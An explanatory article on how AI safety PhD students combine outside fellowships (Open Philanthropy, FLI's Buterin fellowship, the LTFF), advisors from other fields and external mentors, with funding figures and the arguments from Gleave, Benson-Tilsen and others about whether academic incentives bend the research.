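# AI Safety PhD Students with Outside Funding, Off-Topic Advisors and External Mentors

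## How the arrangement works: advisor, funder and outside mentor

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them, because they fail, or because they pursue goals their makers did not intend. AI companies and small nonprofits do much of this work, and few universities have more than one or two professors who specialise in it. A doctoral student in the subject may therefore deal with three parties, where most doctoral students deal mainly with one. A professor who researches something else supervises the degree, a charitable funder pays the stipend and tuition, and a researcher at a nonprofit or company, who has no position at the university, advises on safety.

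People in the field disagree about how well this works. Some tell students to find the best advisor they can, on any topic, and get safety guidance elsewhere. Others expect academic incentives to skew the research regardless of who funds it, and still others advise students to hold out for a supervisor who works on safety. There is very little direct research on the arrangement, so the argument draws on funders' terms, grantmakers' published reasons, students' accounts and general studies of doctoral supervision.

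### Advisor, co-advisor and committee

A PhD in computer science takes roughly five or six years in the United States and three or four in Britain. The advisor (in Britain, the supervisor) is the professor formally responsible for the student. The job combines several duties that could be separated. The advisor agrees on a topic with the student, meets them regularly, reads drafts, tells the department whether progress is adequate, judges when the dissertation is ready for examination, and later writes recommendation letters for job applications. In computer science, the advisor also co-authors many of the student's papers and very often finds the money for the student's salary.

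Some students have more than one advisor. A co-advisor is a second supervisor whom the university formally recognises, and often one professor knows the method while the other knows the problem. Two examples come from the AI fellowship of Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Tan Zhi-Xuan, a 2021 fellow, had two co-advisors at MIT, Vikash Mansinghka and Joshua Tenenbaum. Zhijing Jin, a 2022 fellow, divided her doctorate between the Max Planck Institute in Germany and ETH Zurich and had four supervisors.

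In America, the thesis committee is a group of academics, usually three to five including the advisor, who approve the thesis proposal, review progress and examine the finished dissertation. At British universities, a panel typically reviews the student once a year, and at the end an internal and an external examiner question the student in person. In both systems, the committee or panel sees the work only a handful of times in several years, so it can stop a weak thesis but can seldom guide a project from week to week.

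An external mentor cannot approve a proposal, certify progress or pass a dissertation, and has no obligation to the university if they stop advising the student because of a new job or interest. Some universities let outside researchers sit on a student's committee, which gives a mentor who joins one a formal role, but only when the committee is involved, which is occasional.

### What changes when the advisor does not pay

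Most of what is distinctive about the arrangement comes from how the student is funded. Under a research assistantship, a government agency or company awards a professor a grant for a stated project, the professor hires students to carry it out, and their results go into the report that helps win the next grant. Many professors encourage these students to pursue their own ideas, but the work promised in the grant still has to be done. If the grant is for medical imaging, a student writing a thesis on deceptive behaviour in language models has to fit it around the medical imaging work.

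A teaching assistantship takes up the student's time but does not restrict their research topic, because the department pays them to teach classes and mark papers. A student on a fellowship has to do neither. The funder chooses the student, usually based on the student's own research statement, and covers the stipend and fees directly or through the university.

Under its current scheme for individuals, *Career development and transition funding*, Coefficient Giving looks for cases where its grant would change something. One such case is a graduate student whose existing funding brings "restrictions on their research focus or teaching requirements". Cecil Abungu, who received one of these grants in late 2021 for a doctorate on law and AI at Cambridge, told the funder that without it he would probably have had to do other work to pay for the degree. The grant let him combine the PhD with a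 research programme on AI governance in Africa.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a grantmaking fund within EA Funds that draws on donors in the effective altruism movement, has paid for the same kind of relief. *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (Bergal, Zhang, Habryka and colleagues, 2023) lists $64,000 for Daniel Herrmann's PhD on embedded agency, the theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about. The stated purpose was to free his time from teaching.

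Outside funding gives the student freedom, but it also removes part of the advisor's reason to pay attention. A professor who pays a student from a grant needs that student's results. Without that need, the professor can let the project drift for a year with little harm to the lab. How far this happens has to be inferred from incentives, which do not all point the same way. An advisor still wants co-authored papers and graduates who get good jobs, and may be readier to approve an odd idea when no grant is at risk. The safest conclusion is that, with outside funding, the advisor's involvement depends more on the personal relationship with the student.

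### From engaged advisor to nominal advisor

An advisor is "off-topic" because of their research and "nominal" because of their conduct, so an advisor can be one without being the other. An AI safety specialist who travels constantly can be a nominal advisor, and a statistician with no interest in AI safety can be an excellent advisor.

Off-topic advisors vary in how closely they supervise. For example, a student who wants to build a detector for lies told by language models might have a statistics professor as an advisor. A closely involved professor meets the student every week. She has not read the safety literature and does not intend to, but she notices that the training and test examples overlap, asks whether the improvement exceeds the noise, and makes the student say in advance which result would count as failure. A less involved professor meets the student monthly, reads each paper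 a few days before the deadline, and comments on the writing and the strength of the claims, so the student depends on the external mentor for the choice of question and most of the design. The least involved professor signs the annual form, approves travel, and does not know the thesis topic until the draft arrives.

Past the middle case, an advisor starts to become "nominal" when they stop commenting on the substance of the research (the question, the method, whether the evidence supports the conclusion) and perform only the formal acts. Frequency of meetings is a poor guide, since a weekly half hour about deadlines and paperwork can include no research guidance. A better test is whether someone at the university could still tell the student that an experiment does not work if the outside mentor left. If so, the advisor is off-topic but not nominal.

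Outsiders cannot see how the arrangement works. A departmental web page gives the advisor's name and perhaps the thesis topic, and an unusual pairing of the two is not evidence of neglect. It is only safe to call someone an "off-topic advisor" if the student or the professor has described the relationship that way.

### The fellowships and their terms

The largest scheme was the Open Phil AI Fellowship. UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020) lists a $40,000 stipend, $10,000 for research costs, and tuition and fees for each year from selection to the end of the fifth year of the PhD, so a student selected in the third year got about three years of funding. A year later, the fellowship offered up to five years of support, with the possibility of renewal.

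Open Philanthropy chose five classes of fellows. The fullest record of the sums comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, which has paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants. In the table below, the 2018 row follows Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship*. The 2019 figures and the 2021 sum also come from Good Ventures, and the 2020 figures come from Open Philanthropy.

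| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Award over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | over 180 | $1,135,000 |
| 2019 | 8 | over 175 | $2,325,000 |
| 2020 | 10 | over 380 | $2,300,000 |
| 2021 | 5 | 397 | $1,300,000 |
| 2022 | 11 | – | $1,840,000 |

That makes 41 fellows and about $8.9 million, or about $217,000 each. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists $1,245,000 for 2018, and the funder's 2021 announcement gives about $1,000,000 for four fellows but profiles five. Using Open Philanthropy's figures, the total is closer to $8.7 million. An applicant's chance of getting a fellowship fell from about one in 26 at best in the first year to about one in 80 in 2021.

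Open Philanthropy required little of its fellows in return. It selected them partly for their interest in making the long-term effects of AI a central focus of their research, then gave them "a broad mandate" to decide which kinds of research were most valuable. The 2020 call was open to students interested in any topic within AI. That year's class included Cody Coleman, who worked at Stanford on cutting the cost of producing good models, and Dami Choi, who worked at Toronto on faster and more interpretable training of neural networks. The funder planned gatherings once or twice a year where fellows could meet each other and like-minded researchers, but it left research guidance to the advisor or anyone else the student could find.

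In *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, Bergal (2021) also invited students who already had funding to apply if the fellowship's mission and community appealed to them. Clare Lyle, a fellow in the 2020 class, was at Oxford as a Rhodes Scholar.

The grant list for Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* ends with the 2022 class. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, still pays for doctorates through its career development programme, which accepts applications on a rolling basis from anyone, at any stage, whose career might reduce global catastrophic risks. Proposals may not exceed 250 words, and Coefficient Giving decides case by case instead of choosing an annual class of PhD students. It may turn down a promising candidate who has secured equivalent support elsewhere, so a student with an unrestricted university fellowship, who would have been welcome in 2021, might well get nothing now.

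The closest surviving equivalent is a fellowship named after Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and run by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. According to FLI's *Technical PhD Fellowships*, fellows receive tuition and fees for five years, with a possible extension, a stipend of $40,000 a year at American, British and Canadian universities, and $10,000 for costs such as travel and computing. Open Philanthropy offered the same stipend in 2020, and inflation has since reduced its value. FLI sets conditions on the advisor's support, annual reporting and later jobs at AI companies. It is not taking applications in autumn 2026.

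FLI also restricts the research topic, which Open Philanthropy did not. It funds "AI existential safety research", meaning work on how AI could cause human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe, or technical work that could reduce that risk to a very low level. Interpretability (working out what goes on inside a trained model) counts to the extent that it helps predict catastrophic behaviour. Research on self-driving cars that avoid collisions, or on fairer predictions of reoffending, does not count on its own, and neither does research that simply makes AI systems more capable. A student who leaves a research assistantship for a Buterin fellowship is no longer tied to the professor's grant but must stay within FLI's topic, which the student presumably wanted to work on anyway. This restriction matters most in the third or fourth year, when interests change.

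FLI names 15 doctoral fellows: eight in the class of 2022, three in 2023, two in 2024 and two in 2025. Five of the 2022 fellows were also Open Philanthropy fellows, and the two funders split their costs equally. Open Philanthropy also supplied about 45% of the LTFF's money in 2022, so funding in this area is less diverse than the number of schemes suggests.

The LTFF's grants to doctoral students are mostly small. The fund listed roughly 260 grants made between January 2022 and April 2023. Going by their one-line summaries, sixteen supported ongoing doctoral study, and ten of those were clearly about AI. The ten range from $2,305, for Francis Rhys Ward's PhD in AI safety at Imperial College London, to $139,000, for an anonymous student's dissertation over 25 months. Seven are below $12,000, which is enough to top up a stipend, pay for equipment or cover a gap, but not to replace an advisor's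 grant. Only the largest three, all above $60,000, could have changed who was paying for the student. Together the ten come to about $310,000, slightly less than the single grant of $316,000 that the fund made in June 2022 to SERI MATS, an eight-week mentoring programme.

Newer schemes fund a narrower field. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on how AI systems and people can cooperate, has a fellowship for current and future PhD students who study problems involving several AI systems at once. *PhD Fellowship, Cooperative AI (2026)* lists conference and compute budgets, early access to the latest models where possible, and invitations to gatherings with senior researchers. The gatherings come closer to guidance than a stipend does, though they connect students with a community rather than a particular mentor.

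### How outside guidance reaches an enrolled student

A student with outside funding and an off-topic advisor still has to find someone who knows the subject. Internships are the oldest way to do this. Several members of the 2022 Open Phil class had worked with the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety research centre at Berkeley, before starting their doctorates at Berkeley or elsewhere. Others worked with someone outside their university during the degree. Ethan Perez, in the 2020 class, was a PhD student at New York University who worked with Kyunghyun Cho, a professor there, and Douwe Kiela of Facebook's AI research laboratory.

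Some mentors have a less formal arrangement with the student, in which they hold a regular call, often weekly, and comment on drafts in between. No institution records these arrangements, so they leave few traces. Caleb Parikh, who wrote up the SERI MATS grant in the report by Bergal and colleagues, recalled that when the programme began there were very few openings for junior researchers who wanted to try alignment research (the part of AI safety concerned with making systems pursue the goals people intend). Many of the openings were informal mentorships that began with a cold email or a meeting at a conference, a route that favours students who already know whom to contact.

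Research visits provide more concentrated guidance. In November 2022 the LTFF gave Alan Chan $12,321 for a four-month visit to David Krueger, an alignment researcher then at Cambridge, to study how to test language models for non-myopia, roughly a tendency to act to bring about later consequences. The grant is small compared with a year's stipend, but it may buy more safety guidance than any other grant of its size if the student's basic costs are already covered by someone else.

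Mentored programmes offered a formal version of this arrangement, with an application process. SERI MATS, now MATS, began with seven mentors, including Evan Hubinger, Beth Barnes and John Wentworth, and had fifteen by the time of the LTFF's report. It received many more qualified applicants than it had places. One drawback Parikh saw was that it offered fewer natural routes to a managed position than an internship inside an organisation, but many participants continued with the same mentor afterwards. For a PhD student, continuing with the mentor matters more than the eight-week programme itself, because a dissertation takes years.

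AI companies now run their own schemes. Anthropic announced that the pilot of its Fellows Program would take 10 to 15 fellows for six months from March 2025 and match each with a mentor at the company. Fellows were not employees. Anthropic aimed for each of them to produce a research paper as first or joint first author. The programme was mainly for mid-career technical people moving into safety, but applicants at any stage could apply. Anthropic was willing to take people with other obligations, such as coursework, if they could give the research 40 hours a week. Later cohorts have followed, each announced separately.

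OpenAI (2026) announced its Safety Fellowship in April 2026, and the first cohort runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows work with OpenAI mentors, remotely or from a shared office in Berkeley, and must produce something substantial by the end, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. They get a monthly stipend, computing support and credits for using OpenAI's models, but no access to its internal systems. The announcement doesn't include the amounts, but a news digest, Particle.news' *OpenAI Launches Paid Safety Fellowship for Independent AI Risk Research* (2026), reported a stipend of $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month in computing. If the stipend figure is right, a fellow earns close to $80,000 in under five months, about twice what a Buterin fellow receives in a year.

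A doctoral student cannot easily work forty hours a week for a company and write a thesis at the same time. Either the fellowship project becomes a thesis chapter, which needs the advisor's agreement, or the degree stops for half a year. A student on a research assistantship also has to leave the advisor's project unfinished or hand it to someone else. Leaving is easier for a student with external funding, because the professor's grants do not depend on that student's work. However, the student may not be able to keep both incomes in full. Coefficient Giving asks the people it supports to report other income during the grant and may change the amount or length of the award in response.

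The conflict is sharper for students whose doctorates are in another field. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, invited philosophers from a variety of backgrounds to learn about AI safety and contribute to its conceptual groundwork (*CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023*). The organisers confirmed in the discussion under *Announcing a Philosophy Fellowship for AI Safety* that the programme was full-time. Fellows would have to do any unrelated research of their own in their free time. Research that fitted the programme could count as part of it, so fellows whose theses had already begun to turn towards AI gave up the least.

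Two small grants from the LTFF helped Josiah Lopez-Wild move into AI safety while he kept his place in his doctoral programme. In May 2022 the fund paid $2,500 for a computer he needed for alignment work, including a summer fellowship with PIBBSS, a programme that brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety. The following January it gave him $8,000 as a PhD student working on research related to AI safety.

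### How common the arrangement is

Nobody appears to have published a count of students in this arrangement, or a survey that would allow one. Open Philanthropy has funded 41 fellows and FLI 15, with five people in both groups, so at least 51 students in the classes of 2018 to 2025 had outside safety funding. The LTFF's ten AI grants add at most nine people, because Ward received two, and possibly fewer, because some of the anonymous recipients may already be among the 51.

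The number with an off-topic advisor could be far smaller. Eight of the eleven profiles in the 2022 Open Phil class name an advisor. Three of those eight students worked with David Krueger or Stuart Russell, who both do alignment research. The other five had supervisors in areas such as optimisation, language processing and the theory of deep learning. How many of those supervisors count as off-topic depends on whether work on robustness or generalisation is safety research, and reasonable people in the field disagree about that. The profiles mention an outside mentor only if the student chose to.

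The lower bound omits other students. A student can do safety research on a general scholarship, such as the US National Science Foundation's graduate fellowship. These scholarships also free students from depending on their advisor's grants, but they don't appear in any safety funder's records. Coefficient Giving names only a few recipients of its career grants, as examples. In the period, 52 LTFF grantees asked the fund not to publish any report on their grants.

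## The case for a good advisor first and safety guidance from elsewhere

Several researchers who did their own doctorates in or near AI safety think applicants worry too much about the advisor's topic and should put the quality of the advisor and research group first. They argue that students learn to do research by working for years beside people who are good at it. Universities have many such people, and students can pick up safety knowledge elsewhere. The degree also helps with later jobs whatever the thesis is about.

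The advice is older than most of the fellowships. *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) told readers to find a supervisor with plenty of time for them. Leike, then on DeepMind's safety team, recommended a machine learning PhD because the field was shortest of people with that training. DeepMind was keen to hire them and then have them work on safety.

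### The panel of November 2021

On 7 November 2021, AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people enter the field, asked four doctoral students about graduate study. Pablo Moreno was the only one who said nobody at his university really knew about AI safety. He said the most important thing was to find a good supervisor, because that makes a huge difference to whether a student has enough support and avoids burning out. But he also wanted the supervisor to be open to new topics and willing to let the student go to AI safety camps and conferences. He suggested asking a professor's current students how happy they are and how much freedom they have. If the degree left little room for safety work, he would choose a supervisor who could teach skills useful for it later, such as reinforcement learning.

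Moreno's own doctorate, in Madrid, was on quantum computing. He chose it partly because it seemed the closest thing in physics to AI safety, but later felt it had not been very useful for that purpose. He found outside guidance on safety, but it did little to change what the doctorate was about. He attended an AI Safety Camp and a safety conference in Prague, and did an internship with José Hernández-Orallo, the only professor in Spain he knew of who did some safety work. He also tried to combine his two interests in a project on quantum computing and adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model fail), which led to a publication he was not particularly proud of.

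Stephen Casper, then a first-year PhD student at MIT, said that finding a supervisor who works explicitly on AI safety "can be over-prioritized" relative to finding a good one. He thought most departments with people working on deep learning, AI policy or algorithmic fairness already had suitable supervisors, since those people are also trying to make AI systems work better for us. In his view, explicit safety papers differed from theirs mainly in framing and emphasis. If he is right, many off-topic advisors are much closer to AI safety than they appear from their publications. His argument is more convincing for a student who studies why models fail on unfamiliar inputs than for one who studies whether a model would deceive its developers, a question a fairness researcher may never have had to consider.

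Casper also thought that safety researchers depended less on location than researchers in other fields. He had written two papers with a co-author he had never met. He said that several times a year someone changed how people thought about research directions just by posting something interesting on LessWrong, an online forum where much alignment discussion takes place. He recommended being as good at talking with professors about self-driving cars or biased models as about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do).

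Lewis Hammond, at Oxford, and Rachel Freedman, at Berkeley, talked more about the group around the advisor. Hammond warned that postdocs may do most of the supervision in a busy or famous professor's lab, and he wished he had spoken to them before joining. Freedman told applicants to look for a lab with good collaborators, a good advisor and the freedom to work on topics that interested them. She had wanted a top American programme because she knew of safety research there, but she said that in the few years since, safety work had become much more acceptable in labs not explicitly about safety.

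There are two reasons to be careful with the panel's advice. First, Hammond's strongest statement, that students should "fairly strongly prioritise" good advisors over safety relevance, was about undergraduates, who need research experience to get into a competitive master's or PhD. An undergraduate project lasts months, whereas researchers often stay near their thesis topic for years. Second, Casper and Freedman had not taken the option they were describing. Casper's advisor was Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Freedman's was Stuart Russell, both of whom do alignment research.

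### Gleave's argument for the PhD

In 2021, Adam Gleave, co-founder of the alignment nonprofit FAR AI, was telling applicants to give a programme's quality more weight than its topic. He made a fuller argument on 14 March 2024 in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (Gleave, 2024), a post that Alejandro Ortega and Sean McGowan first drafted from conversations with him. The post is aimed at people who want to become research leads, by which he meant people who come up with research ideas, choose between them and decide how to respond to the results.

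Gleave's case is mostly about how fast a student gets feedback. Testing an idea can take six months, but an experienced mentor can often tell straight away whether it is promising. A student working alone might therefore test about ten ideas in five years, while one who brings a mentor a new idea every week could get feedback on more than two hundred. The comparison somewhat overstates the mentor's value, because a mentor's prediction can be wrong. Still, it explains why Gleave cares so much about the advisor's research ability, since the student is learning to reproduce the advisor's judgement.

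Gleave also thinks the advisor's incentives are "reasonably aligned" with the student's. A professor's reputation depends partly on how their students do, so the professor wants the student to publish well-regarded first-author papers and get a good research job. This incentive is just as strong when a foundation pays the stipend. But it is weaker than the pressure of a grant deadline, because a professor with many students can build a reputation on the few who do best while another drifts. A commenter on the post was less optimistic, saying that advisors have no strong incentive to put effort into training students, and often don't.

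Gleave expects an ordinary PhD to do an excellent job of training students to get ideas to work, but to give them very little help in judging whether the results matter for safety. He recommends making up for this with safety conferences, time in a shared office for safety researchers in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, and an internship with a nonprofit or a company's safety team. He thinks it is fine for students to work on other people's ideas in the first year or two, even ideas unrelated to safety, in return for close feedback. Meanwhile, he thinks they should write short proposals and show them to safety researchers, who can comment on how the work would reduce harm, and to other AI researchers, who can comment on whether it is feasible and technically interesting.

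Gleave's recommendation doesn't extend to every off-topic advisor. He wants applicants to ask, among other things, how interested a supervisor is in AI safety. He also thinks an engineering job at a top safety nonprofit is probably better than a PhD at a low-ranked programme where nobody works on safety. According to Foresight Institute's *Adam Gleave*, he did his own PhD with Russell at Berkeley on an Open Philanthropy fellowship. He therefore had both outside funding and an advisor who knew the subject. He has also argued for funding academic groups that focus on safety.

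### The dispute about advisors' integrity

The sharpest objection came from a reader on LessWrong, who said that many PhDs teach bad methods of inference and a style of writing meant to sound clever and hide the argument, and that some give students a reason to commit fraud. If the only advisor available did not seem to produce clear and honest work, this reader thought "almost any other job" would be better preparation for a research career. The objection matters more for this view than for its rivals because someone who ranks advisors by reputation and sets the topic aside could easily choose a well-known lab with bad habits.

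One commenter in the Gleave thread accepted much of this. They agreed that some labs put publishing above everything else or overlook results that fail to replicate, and that applicants should question current students before accepting an offer. But they argued that even a mediocre PhD teaches students to compare a method with a baseline, repeat experiments with different random seeds and report uncertainty. The commenter often found these practices missing from safety research by people who had neither done a PhD nor had close mentoring. Students also learn from lab mates, postdocs, classes and peer reviewers, and the commenter had seen plenty of people with flawed advisors become fine researchers.

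Neither side offered any data, and the reply conceded that PhD admissions might explain the good outcomes, since departments pick people who would probably have done well elsewhere. The examples of basic technique are more persuasive, because a reader can check for them in a paper. A statistician or a computer vision professor can also teach these techniques as well as an alignment researcher can. But people outside the lab can't easily make up for a dishonest advisor, because an external mentor sees the results that the student sends and is unlikely to see how the lab arrived at them.

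Ryan Carey raised a different doubt in his comment on Gleave's post. He agreed with almost all of it but asked where the training leads, because he saw few attractive jobs for a research lead in AI safety. He said large funders mostly wanted work in areas they had already chosen, small funders were slow and funded one year at a time, and academic jobs paid much less than working on someone else's research. Carey described himself as a research lead who was tempted to leave the field for a while.

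### Hammond's advice on working with the advisor

Hammond returned to the subject around the end of 2024 in a guide to doing a PhD in AI safety, listed in EA Forum's *Academia*. The guide leaves open whether to do one. He tells students to write their own research agenda that explains how their work would reduce the risks from AI and where each project fits, and that differs from their supervisor's. He suggests setting aside at least a day for a first draft and returning to it repeatedly.

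He also tells students to play to their advisor's strengths, and says that ideally the advisor will mention the student's research in their own talks. These two pieces of advice are in tension, but a student can follow both by choosing the question and letting the advisor's expertise shape the method. For example, the student with a statistics professor could decide alone to study lie detection in language models, then set up the project so that its hardest part is estimating how often the detector raises a false alarm. The professor would then have a problem worth thinking about without needing to read the safety literature. A project whose hardest part was deciding what counts as a lie would make little use of the professor's expertise.

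For everything else, Hammond advises students to look outside the group. They should ask senior researchers whose work they admire which problems need attention, write to people they don't know, and use research visits and internships to make connections. He is fine with students spending some time on work that other people find exciting, since the research community is then more likely to listen to them later. But he warns them not to absorb the community's tastes without noticing.

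### What the advice depends on

All of this assumes that students can find external mentors, that their advisors will let them work with those mentors, and that skills learned on one topic carry over to another.

People disagree about how many mentors are available. Gleave argues against independent research partly because few people can teach someone to generate and judge research ideas and have time to do so. He thinks most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week, and that comments on a document every three months are unlikely to be enough. If he is right, a doctoral student who wants outside safety guidance has to find it among the same few people. One reader disagreed with him, citing the growing number of mentors at MATS and saying that very many researchers would gladly give 30 minutes a week.

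Both figures come to about 26 hours a year, so the disagreement is about how long mentors continue. Another reader pointed out that MATS mentorships last for a limited time, while a PhD lasts several years. At 30 minutes a week, the original eight-week programme would have provided about four hours. The first reader thought a good fraction of mentors would be happy to continue afterwards but did not know of any figures. Caleb Parikh similarly observed in the LTFF's report that many early participants stayed with their mentors, but gave no number. A doctoral student can probably manage with less mentoring than an independent researcher, because the advisor can still help with experiments and writing.

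Outside funding makes the advisor's consent easier to get, but students still need it. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* (online by March 2026), by a former student who left a PhD in technical AI safety in Germany, describes two ways of losing the freedom that attracts people to a doctorate. Sometimes a professor hires the student for a particular project, and a fellowship solves that problem. Sometimes the supervisor dislikes an idea, and the student is then unlikely to pursue it even if it is good. A fellowship helps much less with that, since the advisor still has to approve the thesis. For a student with a fellowship, a supervisor's openness to new topics and outside contacts, which is Moreno's test, is therefore at least as important as their standing in the field.

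Good experimental habits transfer easily, but a student writing a thesis outside safety may not learn to tell which results matter for it. A reader with a PhD in cognitive psychology and neuroscience thought that students usually spend less than 1% of their working time learning to develop and evaluate research programmes. They also thought that someone whose PhD was not in AI safety would have wasted most of five years on loosely related work. The 1% figure is one person's guess, based on experience in another discipline, but Moreno's view of his own doctorate is similar.

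### What shorter timelines change

The advice dates mostly from a time when many people in the field expected AI to take a decade or more to transform the economy. In 2024, Gleave estimated that becoming a research lead takes about five years, so the investment looks poor if transformative AI is likely within five years and much better if it is ten years away. A student who starts in autumn 2026 and takes five years will finish in 2031.

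One reader pointed out that people often confuse "within ten years" with "in about ten years". If AI could arrive at any time in the decade, it might arrive next year, when a student who is still training has contributed nothing. Another replied that research does not have to be useful in every possible future. If a PhD makes someone's research three times as good, doing that research for half as long still produces one and a half times as much value. But the factor of three was only an illustration, and the same reader thought that people motivated by the risk of human extinction should not do PhDs unless they contribute directly to alignment.

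Alex Lawsen (2023) had reached a similar position a year earlier in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*. He thought timelines should matter less to the decision than people assumed, but he accepted that a PhD purely for building skills looks worse if they are very short. Shorter timelines therefore weaken the case for a good advisor much more when the student plans to postpone safety work. At the 2021 panel, Hammond described people who did little or no safety work during their PhDs so that they would be in a strong position to do it later, a plan that requires plenty of time after the PhD. A student whose off-topic advisor allows safety research from the first year can contribute during the PhD, but also needs an external mentor from the first year.

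The case against doing a PhD at all has also become stronger. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger describes a widespread feeling among researchers that anyone who wants to study the most advanced models has to work in industry, though he says some company employees have little more access than academics. According to the article, the time needed to write papers also puts off safety researchers who expect human-level AI soon. Writing papers is a large part of what a strong advisor teaches, so the training is worth less to a student who expects to work with those researchers.

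The people who gave the original advice do not appear to have withdrawn it. Others have restated it with more emphasis on the option to leave. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, a post for junior safety researchers applying to start in autumn 2025, argues that applying takes little effort and that students can leave a PhD if something better comes up. The former student in Germany agrees that students can leave and thinks many more should. A reader who objected to that student's post still recommended a PhD to anyone who wants to do research and can get a place, because it is the easiest source of research funding for someone without a doctorate, and because students can attend fellowships, research programmes and training events while enrolled.

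## The case that academic incentives bend the research anyway

The advice to choose a good advisor, whatever their field, assumes that students with outside funding can study what they like. Some alignment researchers doubt this. They argue that a professor still supervises the student and reviewers still judge the papers, and that over several years both pull the research towards what they already value.

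The main source for this view is a LessWrong comment thread under *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety*, a report on hiring by yams, Jones and colleagues that MATS staff posted on 24 May 2024. The report draws on 31 interviews with senior researchers, funders and others in the field. Funders of independent researchers said there were plenty of talented applicants, but they wanted more proposals in a few established research directions and fewer speculative new agendas.

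Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who by his own account spent about a decade on the hardest parts of alignment, thought this was backwards. He wanted funders to back bright newcomers who would think from scratch about the core problems, by which he meant how to design an AI with general abilities that does what people would want, whatever technology it is built on. He suspected that a young person would struggle to get a year's salary to start a three-year attempt, with a review after the first year.

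Ryan Kidd, a co-author of the report who helps run MATS, replied that this sounded a lot like funding more exploratory PhDs in AI safety. He offered to consider applications himself, since he has a grant budget from the funding platform Manifund. Benson-Tilsen answered that a PhD would suit only people who could ignore the opinions of everyone around them, including their funders and advisors. He added that taking support on those terms might be unethical, depending on the context.

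### Why a professor's promise may mean little

Benson-Tilsen's example was the Buterin fellowship, for which FLI requires an advisor to confirm support for the student's safety research. He called this rule extremely reasonable, even necessary, but questioned how reliable the confirmation is. A professor who signs gets a student whom someone else pays for, and so has a reason to sign even without much enthusiasm for the work. As he understood it, academics have an incentive to be dishonest if that brings in funding, though he said he was not sure.

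FLI also publishes a list of academics in its AI existential safety community that applicants can use to look for a supervisor. Benson-Tilsen knew about a dozen of them at least slightly, and guessed that "maybe 1.5ish" would happily support a student doing truly exploratory work. He said he could be wrong and asked for more data. He later explained that he had counted David Krueger as about 0.7, so the figure is closer to a sum of probabilities than a count of people.

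Even a willing professor has to convince a student with an unusual idea that the willingness is real. Benson-Tilsen guessed that perhaps one professor on the list, or none, would manage this, and a student sent to the list could not tell which one.

Joe Collman was a little more generous (*All of Joe Collman's Comments + Replies*). He could see himself recommending three or four people on the list, if they agreed at the outset that the work was exploratory and that the student had to publish either nothing or a small number of papers fixed in advance. He thought another ten or so were not obviously a terrible idea but probably not great, and that most of the rest had written nothing to suggest they knew what the core problems were.

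The two estimates broadly agree, but neither man reported asking the professors or their students. Published work shows what interests a professor, but it is much weaker evidence of how they treat a student who wants to do something else. *An appraisal of the Future of Life Institute*, by someone who was helping to review applications for the fellowship, gives a more favourable view of the same community. It credits FLI with making the academic route into AI safety clearer and introducing researchers who live far from the main centres. The reviewer also found most of the applications outstanding. These observations are evidence about the students and the network, but not about how much freedom the students get once they enrol.

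### Who can judge the work

Benson-Tilsen's next argument would hold even if every professor were sincere. He thinks no existing academic structure, whether journals, conferences, peer review or professors, is aimed at the core problems, so none of them offers a way to judge whether a student is making progress. FLI asks applicants for a technical specification of their proposed research, and he objected that nobody can yet specify the research most worth funding.

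Suppose a student wants to work out what it would mean for an artificial mind to have values. After a year of reading and discarded arguments, the student has nothing to show the department. A sympathetic advisor suggests a narrower project, such as measuring whether language models give consistent answers to moral questions. The student finishes it in six months, and a conference accepts the paper. Reviewers ask for a larger experiment, the student runs one for a second paper, and by the fourth year the student is an expert on consistency tests. Nobody acts in bad faith, and the advisor does a good job by ordinary standards.

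In reply, Kidd drew on Adam Gleave's argument that PhD students get three to five years of funding and, with a hands-off advisor, can work on almost any topic, which leaves time for two or more risky agendas. Kidd added that guaranteed funding, such as the Buterin fellowship, eased his worry that others would steer exploratory research, and that students worried about drifting from their priorities could work from an AI safety office in Berkeley, Boston or London. Benson-Tilsen responded by quoting Gleave's remarks that advisors want well-regarded papers from their students and that the pressure to publish teaches students to write for conferences. Gleave meant these remarks as reassurance, but Benson-Tilsen thought they described the people whose opinions the student would have to ignore.

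An advisor's incentive can give them a reason to help a student and also influence what they help with. The freedom Gleave described depends on a hands-off advisor, and a student who finds one may give up the close feedback that was Gleave's main reason for recommending a PhD.

### What funders could say

As a remedy, Benson-Tilsen proposed that the funder tell students that the money is for finding new approaches to the core problems and that academic structures cannot judge whether they have succeeded. Students could still try to impress some part of academia, but they should know that this goal was "non-overlapping with the purpose of this PhD funding". He did not claim that this wording would solve the problem, and offered it as a rough suggestion because he knew of no good way to do it.

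Such a statement would take almost no effort, and students who report to the funder each year would know that a year without papers need not count against them. But it would bind only the funder. The department still decides whether the student is making progress, the examiners still have to pass the thesis, and a future employer will probably look at the publication list.

Collman's condition goes further because it involves the advisor. Before accepting a place, a student can ask the advisor to agree on a number of papers, which is much harder to reinterpret later than a general promise of support. Students with their own funding are in a better position to ask, but they would still need to check the department's graduation requirements, which the advisor may not be able to waive.

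### What a scholarship buys

In an older EA Forum discussion, an anonymous author proposed up to three scholarships a year for PhD students in AI safety, arguing that students who bring money are best placed to negotiate good supervision, a good university and freedom in their research. One commenter called this the key premise and doubted it, especially for the United States. The commenter said good candidates there rarely go without funding, and even students with their own money usually have to work on something that excites their supervisor if they want much support. The commenter was unsure and asked people with machine learning PhDs to respond.

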